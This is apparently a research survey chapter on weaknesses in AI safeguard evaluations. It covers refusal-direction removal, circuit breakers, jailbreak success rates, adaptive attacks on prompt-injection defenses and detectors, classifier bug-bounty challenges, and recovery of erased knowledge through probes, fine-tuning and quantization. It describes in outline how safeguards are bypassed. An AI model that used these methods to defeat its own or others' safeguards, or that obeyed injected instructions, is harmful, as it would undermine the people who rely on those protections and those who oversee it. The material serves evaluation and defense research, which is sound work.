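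Permanently removing r from Llama-2's 7-billion-weight chat model gave a success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included safety guidelines. The prompt offers little protection to an open model, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave it out.

Later studies found a more complicated mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the original result came from English. It also summarizes work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other work that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing a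 model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused harmful and harmless requests.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to steer in this way. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in such models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. Changing the activations had less effect when the written reasoning already leaned toward refusal, unless the model could rewrite that reasoning.

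### Circuit breakers and written policies

Two methods from 2024 were designed to affect more than the opening words of a response. One, Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, disrupts the activations that accompany harmful output. They argued that these activations are the same whichever attack produces the output, so disrupting them should work even against attacks that developers did not anticipate.

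Training starts with a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy that it modifies. It uses harmful texts s, on which the activations should change, and ordinary texts and refusals u, on which they should stay the same. The loss is

$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}}(s),h_{\text{new}}(s))\big) + c_u\,\big\|h_{\text{old}}(u)-h_{\text{new}}(u)\big\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction until they no longer resemble the old ones, and the model typically produces nonsense or a refusal. The second term preserves everything else. During training, the weight c_s falls and c_u rises, shifting the emphasis from disrupting harmful output to preserving useful output.

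Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and automated attacks. They also tested Cygnet, a version of the model that combined circuit breakers with related methods. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
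| Known jailbreaks written by people | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Automated suffix search | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Attacker alters the model's numerical input directly | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |

Known jailbreaks worked less well against the refusal-trained model than harmful requests sent without an attack, so a test limited to those jailbreaks would have made the model look safer than it was. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of circuit breakers on six categories of harm, and each version's robustness in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on.

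OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the developer's safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and adds the relevant part of the policy to its prompts. The model then writes reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the results, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as scored by another model that can read the policy. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained this way, reached the top of the scale on many of the company's hardest safety tests and that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations.

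### What the early tests left out

Early tests of refusal mostly used requests and jailbreaks that people had written, so they left out text that no person would write. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou published an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search uses the model's gradients to find strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so it exploits the shallowness of refusal training that Qi and colleagues later measured. Some strings also worked on models other than the one used to find them.

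Arditi and colleagues list HarmBench results that show how compliance varies with the type of input. Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model complied with 0.0% of direct requests and 0.1% of human-written jailbreaks, but 34.5% of requests with a suffix tailored to each request. For Alibaba's Qwen 7B, the three figures were 7.0%, 28.4% and 79.5%.

Ordinary tests also didn't cover attackers who change the model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2's chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its answers. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals, so a customer may remove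 some of the protection by accident.

The tests of circuit breakers covered suffix search and attacks on the model's internals, but used only single messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to hold multi-turn conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The testers saw only a chat window. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and GPT-4o both had to confirm a success. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, against which most automated attacks had never succeeded. Against the other three defenses, their success rates were 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined results of six automated attacks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on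 the defense.

For image classifiers, a black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a sign of masked gradients. Here the human attackers more likely did better because they could hold a conversation, since about 92% of their successes took more than one message. But Li and colleagues did not also limit the same people to single messages, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human skill. They also caution against comparing the 70.4% directly with the original results of zero, because the two tests differed in other ways.

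In their paper's abstract, Zou and colleagues claimed protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". They limited this claim to "single-turn conversations" only in the conclusion. Li and colleagues' result refutes the broad claim but not the narrower one.

Another early test did challenge the original claim within its stated scope. Zou and colleagues had let an attacker alter the model's numerical input directly, which they called unrealistically strong, and reported attack success rates below 10% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this type of attack and reached 100%. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers again in 2025.

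Weak attacks are harder to spot in language models than in image classifiers. For image classifiers, one warning sign of a weak attack is that it fails even with no limit on distortion. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sign does not carry over to language models. Automated attacks on them often fail even when the model is undefended and the input is unlimited, because the attacks have to search through combinations of words. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor search, and the paper concludes that current attacks overestimate robustness.

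### Refusal in deployed models

Developers now test for much of what the early evaluations left out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published with the model in June 2026, describes multi-message tests, which the company updates as attackers change their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on refusal with the production filters switched off. One set of tests uses a fixed list of jailbreaks, half of them from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Another uses attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several messages. The model passes this second set only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts.

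OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the tests may favor Astra. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed list consists of attacks designed to work on earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, and the cyberattack tests may have been built the same way. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers, which is stronger evidence of progress.

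A persistent attacker still has good odds against a model with a refusal rate of 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

Newer models are not always better at refusing. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behavior on the company's website.

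Outside testers usually attack the whole deployed system, which includes filters as well as refusal. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the effort varied widely. In biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method and more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the second. The institute credits the increase to a combination of deliberative alignment, filters and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the extra time can't be attributed to refusal training alone.

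Protection was much weaker outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, reported that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. Scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

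The gap between developers persisted in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two leading models held in July, while those of two others were broken for under $300. The UK institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

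### One layer among several

Developers can reply that they never meant refusal training to stop every attack, and that a jailbreak of the model alone is weak evidence about a system with other defenses. OpenAI's recent documents support this. The Astra system card states that its jailbreak section "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack", and *Path to Astra* lists refusal alongside filters that act during a conversation and detection of abusive users afterward.

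None of the documents from 2024 claimed that refusal would stop every attack, but they said little about the limits of their methods. OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment emphasized precise adherence to policy and strong generalization, and did not present the method as one layer among several. Zou and colleagues said circuit breakers could work alongside monitoring, but they also called input and output filters cumbersome and often vulnerable, and considered it an advantage that their method needed no additional "guard" model. A reader could reasonably have concluded that circuit breakers were a replacement for filters.

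The reply also does not help with open models. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the filters that came with them, which leaves refusal as the only safeguard. The UK institute notes that basic techniques can remove it with few resources. The developer cannot fix copies that people already have. Davies estimated that open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

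## Filters and prompt-injection defenses tested with too little effort

Besides refusal training, deployed systems rely on filters and defenses against prompt injection. Injection is most dangerous for agents (models that act through tools), because an instruction planted in a web page or file can make an agent send an email or delete data. Developers often tested these defenses only against existing attacks, or gave the attacker few attempts.

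### Four designs and what they assume

The easiest defense is to change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are reminders meant to keep an injection from distracting the model, and they don't help if the injected text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, automatically searches for a prompt that makes the model refuse known attacks.

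Other developers train the model on known attacks. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this for prompt injection, and circuit breakers do it for jailbreaks. This approach works only if future attacks resemble the training examples, and the history of image classifiers is discouraging. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made those classifiers robust only when it generated new attacks throughout training.

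A detector is a separate program that reads the input or output and blocks anything suspicious. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary product. A detector can stop an injection only if the injection looks different from legitimate text. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, so a stricter detector blocks more harmless pages.

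The fourth design uses a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably followed instructions in that text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text, not the user's request. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a replaceable key secret, but an attacker who has read about MELON knows about the second run and can write text that makes the agent act differently in it.

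Developers commonly test such defenses on AgentDojo, a static benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, Slack and office work. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model to find and delete injected text before the agent reads it. Shi and colleagues tried four fixed attack templates on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. At least one template worked in 54.53% of cases with no defense, and in none with GPT-4.1 as the filter. They also report that PromptArmor resisted attacks designed against it.

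Results on one fixed list of attacks may not carry over even to another fixed list. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks on one benchmark, but it missed 48.78% of attacks that used AgentDojo's templates.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked all the defenses above except PromptArmor, twelve in total. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. The team used four kinds of attack and chose for each defense the ones it thought most likely to work:

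- Gradient search is the 2023 method of Andy Zou's team, described in the last section. It is unreliable on language models, and Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model writes an input, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions per target and updated the attacker model's weights along the way.
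- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries.
- For the human attacks, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and 98% against RPO. They also broke StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. When Nasr and colleagues ran a single fixed template against the same model, 5% of attacks succeeded.

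The table gives their results for the other seven defenses on two models. The static attack is one fixed AgentDojo template, and all figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
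| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer who tested on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defense that did nothing.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, where search succeeded 71% of the time, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74.23% to 39.18%. MELON's protection depended partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. On a third model, Llama 3.3, search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

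As a group, people did better than the automated search, even though they did not know which defenses they might face. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares a group, often of hundreds, with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the gap between 69% and 100% may therefore reflect the number of attackers and attempts.

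### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 1% and k is 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, so a defense that stops 99% of attempts fails against nearly two in three attackers who try 100 times. In the human contest, participants beat a challenge that combined MELON with GPT-5, although only 1.1% of submissions succeeded.

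An attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that jailbreak rates also depend on the threat model and the judge. It calls for evaluators to set the number of attempts in advance.

Real attempts are not independent. Learning from failures raises an attacker's chances above what the formula gives, but differences between targets can lower them. Suppose that every attempt succeeds on 1% of targets and no attempt succeeds on the other 99%. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but a hundred attempts on each target would break only 1% of targets, not the 63.4% the formula gives.

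Both effects appear in results for BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector that reads web pages before an agent does. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the detector partly on injections from real websites, then tested it with an attacker that starts with an existing injection and revises it after each failure. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks against an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

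| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

An attack's success rate after many attempts has to be measured, because it can't be reliably calculated from the rate after fewer. With the detector in place, the first attempt succeeded 1.37% of the time. If later attempts had been independent and no better, about 10% of tasks would have been broken within eight attempts. The measured rate was 60.35%, because the attacker learned from its failures. If eight such blocks of eight attempts had been independent, they would have broken 99.9% of tasks. The measured rate after 64 attempts was only 84.18%, because the tasks where early attempts failed were harder than average.

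BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but this prevented few successful attacks because only 4% of those injections worked on the unprotected agent. The revised injections were the dangerous ones, and 848 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that the detector had let through.

The detector slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98 (counting each failure as 64). It gave more protection against attacks meant to change something, such as a file or a message, than against those meant only to corrupt an answer. For attacks meant to change something, the success rate after 64 attempts fell from 82.13% to 66.67%. But the detector also flagged 6.93% of harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

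The choice of agent mattered more than the detector. With no detector, the same kind of attacker succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% against the open model Kimi K2. A model may also follow an attack that it can recognize. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

### Web agents attacked in ten rounds

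*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows that even a few attempts can be enough to defeat a defense. The benchmark puts pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up makes an ordinary-looking request, such as signing in again, but its button leads to a page or download that the attacker controls. The attacker had a description of the defense but not its weights, and could test at most ten versions of each page. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defense raised an alarm.

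The adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against ten defenses for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against eleven defenses for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. These averages are weak evidence of how much adaptation helped, because the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defense, and most defenses barely lowered those rates. Several of the same defenses had cut success to almost zero on an older benchmark, where the pop-ups openly stated the attacker's goal.

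Adapting the attack made the most difference against the few defenses that had stopped many of the fixed pop-ups. Against one of these, a detector called SnapGuard that examines screenshots, attack success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents with the extra page information. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which was set off by plain borders that the fixed pages happened to have. SnapGuard had therefore scored well mostly without recognizing attacks.

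Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their own attack pages, which reduced the attack success rate to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% does not measure how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

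### Is an attacker with an unlimited budget realistic?

Nasr and colleagues say they set the attack budget high on purpose, to find out whether a defense works at all. They are answering the objection that real attackers have limited time and money, so a defense that fails only against huge effort may be good enough.

Their own results show that modest effort broke most of these defenses. Successful searches typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model, with a median of 37 for Meta SecAlign. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, out of a limit of 800. Against BrowseSafe-Guard, eight attempts were enough for most tasks.

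The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. In the tests of detectors, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who plants text on a website may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it, and a company can block an account that keeps getting flagged. An attacker can get around this by practicing on a private copy, but only if they can obtain or imitate the defense. Zhang and colleagues tuned pages on one small open model and then tried them, unchanged, on two others with the same defenses. On average, 84% to 95% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of agent.

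Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. This is narrower than a claim of robustness, and their results do not contradict it.

### Claims measured in hours

Researchers can answer this objection by stating how much effort a defense has withstood, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate training examples from the list, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. One filter checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold.

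The claim covered only universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so an occasional answer is much less dangerous.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and published it as "over 3,000". No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six with a level of detail similar to that model's.

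The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the test aimed only at universal jailbreaks. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps (Willison, 2025). Participants did extract some harmful information, but the headline result leaves this out.

The result also left out a flaw in the surrounding software. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the infrastructure, not the classifiers. That distinction is fair if the claim covers only the classifiers, but an attacker can use either kind of weakness.

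The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version stopped more than 95% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

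The challenge showed that the public could find a universal jailbreak for this system within a week. Before the challenge ended, Anthropic had said that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. It also pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough and because the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

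Total hours are a poor measure of the effort needed to break a defense. The 3,700 hours average about 11 per participant, and the total does not show how long the winner worked or how one expert would fare with 3,700 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours, described in the last section, are more useful for a claim about effort because they measure how long an expert needed to succeed.

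Anthropic later moved toward measuring attackers' effort in queries rather than hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of a newer version of the classifiers under largely the same rules, with eight questions and a pass mark of half the unprotected model's score. It counts queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, which excludes participants who may have used their access for something other than attacking the system. Queries are easier to count than hours, but a query count doesn't measure the attackers' skill.

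### A check in ordinary code

Some defenses have withstood long adaptive attacks because they don't rely on a model's judgment. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secret strings in the instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot. An attacker model tried to extract them, with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

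Every defense that relied on the chatbot to protect its own secrets failed. Rules such as "never reveal credentials" lasted 49 rounds. A version of Prompt Sandwiching lasted 277 rounds and would have looked strong in a short test, because its worst leak after 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its worst leak eventually scored 0.95. The failures came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks.

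The defense that worked was a few lines of ordinary code that compared each response with the secret instructions and blocked it if it repeated any part of them. It let through no detected leaks in 15,000 attacks. An attacker's wording can change what a model does, but not how the code compares text. The code also only has to check for a short list of secrets, not every way of asking for them.

This result shows only that the secrets did not get out word for word. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, like the filter, relied on exact text matches. If the chatbot had paraphrased its instructions, or given a secret in code or one letter at a time, the filter would have missed the leak and the score would have been zero. Codes are a realistic threat, since ciphers were among the most successful methods in Anthropic's public challenge. The approach also needs a complete list of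 what must not get out. A company can list its passwords, but not every possible explanation of how to make a weapon.

Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, which decide an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these defenses were certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios, because injected text cannot change a plan that is already complete. But these defenses suit only tasks that an agent can plan without first reading the untrusted text.

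## Erasure tested only through the model's answers

Nobody can list every dangerous answer for a filter to block, so some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, a method called erasure or unlearning. If it works, a jailbreak has no such knowledge to extract, and the protection lasts even after people download the weights and switch off the filters.

A report that erasure worked can mean that the model no longer shows the knowledge or that it no longer contains it. A model that writes gibberish whenever a question touches on dangerous biology has stopped showing what it knows, but it may still contain all of it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the stronger claim an exact form. Take a question that nobody can answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948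 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the erasure method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If the correct answer had been 1949, the weights after erasure would be the same, apart from randomness in training.

Developers usually test erasure by asking the model questions about what they tried to erase. If it still answers well, the erasure has failed. Poor answers support the claim that the model no longer gives out the knowledge when asked, but not the stronger claim that the knowledge is gone. Several developers made the stronger claim anyway, and later researchers refuted it using kinds of access that the original tests had left out.

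### How developers erase a concept

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt. Erased Stable Diffusion, a method from 2023, fine-tunes the generator so that the name of an unwanted concept leads it away from that concept. The generator learns to predict the following noise:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

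Here x_t is the unfinished image at step t, c is the concept's name, and η sets the strength of the erasure. On the right-hand side, ε_θ is the noise that the original generator predicts, with or without the name in the prompt. The difference in brackets is how much the name changes that prediction, and the new weights θ* reverse the change. A request for a Van Gogh then produces a painting in some other style. But the formula only covers the input c, so the generator can satisfy it and still be able to paint like Van Gogh, as long as the name no longer triggers that ability.

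Methods for language models usually need two collections of text: a forget set on the unwanted subject and a retain set of things the model should still know. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set, so the loss to minimize is

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

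where α sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead treats the forget set as examples of bad answers.

During training, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's activations in some layers when the text is hazardous and preserves them when it is not. Afterward, hazardous topics make the model's activations noisy, so its answers turn to gibberish. The paper that introduced RMU also introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

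### Image generators and inputs that match no word

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested all seven erasure methods they could find for Stable Diffusion. Five change the model's weights, and two steer the model away from the concept as it generates an image. The paper on Erased Stable Diffusion had described its method as permanent and "not easy to circumvent". The original tests mostly used prompts that named the concept or something close to it.

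A generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Pham and colleagues bypassed the words and searched directly for numbers that would make the erased model reproduce example pictures, leaving its weights unchanged. For most concepts, the search used 6 to 30 pictures and 1,000 steps on one AI chip.

When the prompt named one of ten erased objects, such as a church or a parachute, an image classifier recognized the object in 9.9% of the pictures on average. With the numbers from the search, it recognized the object in 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original generator. For the faces of two actors, recognition rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. The same numbers also worked in the original Stable Diffusion, which suggests that erasure had removed the link between a name and a concept but not the concept itself.

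Some combinations of erasure method and concept resisted the attack. For example, a model erased with Forget-Me-Not still produced no recognizable churches. But Pham and colleagues found that models that resisted the attack could also produce poor images for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

This attacker needs the weights and feeds in arbitrary numbers, which a visitor typing prompts into a website cannot do. The result therefore refutes the claim of permanent removal, but not a claim limited to typed prompts. Other attacks search for ordinary text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that finds a suitable prompt without access to the image generator.

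### Language models under closer inspection

One of the first language models to have a topic erased was "Who's Harry Potter", a 2023 version of Llama-2. Its developers fine-tuned it on text in which generic words replaced names and terms from the novels. They then had GPT-4 rate the model's writing for familiarity with Harry Potter, and the score fell by 77%.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this familiarity score favored the method, because it rises when the model uses specific terms that the training had taught it to avoid. They asked trivia questions instead. The erased model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only slightly worse on questions with two options. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations. On easy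 questions, the probes were as accurate on the erased model as on the original. Some of the erasure did generalize, since the familiarity score stayed below the original model's when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian or added jailbreaks.

RMU was a harder target because its developers had already tested it with probes and an automated search for jailbreaks. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked it with full access to the model. For comparison, they also attacked a model erased with NPO and one given ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

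| What the attacker does | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reads answers from the model's inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adds machine-optimized text before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deletes a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removes one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
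| Fine-tunes on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

RMU did best when the attacker only read the inner layers, which was close to the test its developers had used. In the four tests below that, the attacker recovered more from RMU than from refusal training. A model can therefore still contain knowledge that probes can't read, so even a proof that no linear probe can read a concept would not show that the concept is gone from the weights. NPO held up better, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

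The automated jailbreak search failed against RMU in the original tests partly because RMU's noise disrupts it. This failure was much like gradient masking in image classifiers. Łucki and colleagues changed the search to look for text that would stop the model from recognizing the subject as hazardous.

RMU's developers assumed that attackers would not have access to the weights, so most of these attacks fall outside their threat model. They had also reported that fine-tuning could undo their method. But the attacks refute the broader belief that erasure removes knowledge that refusal training only hides. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that simple changes to the prompt, which require no access to the weights, also brought back some of the erased knowledge, though Łucki and colleagues describe the amounts as moderate.

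### Compression that undoes erasure

Erased knowledge can also come back without an attacker. People often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, to run it on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on models trained to forget a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The paper used four erasure methods that are also designed to preserve other knowledge. Before quantization, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Quantizing them to 4 bits per weight raised this average to 83%, while quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

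Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, Δ is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If erasure has moved a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56. The two weights become about 3.1 and 7.8, so the change survives.

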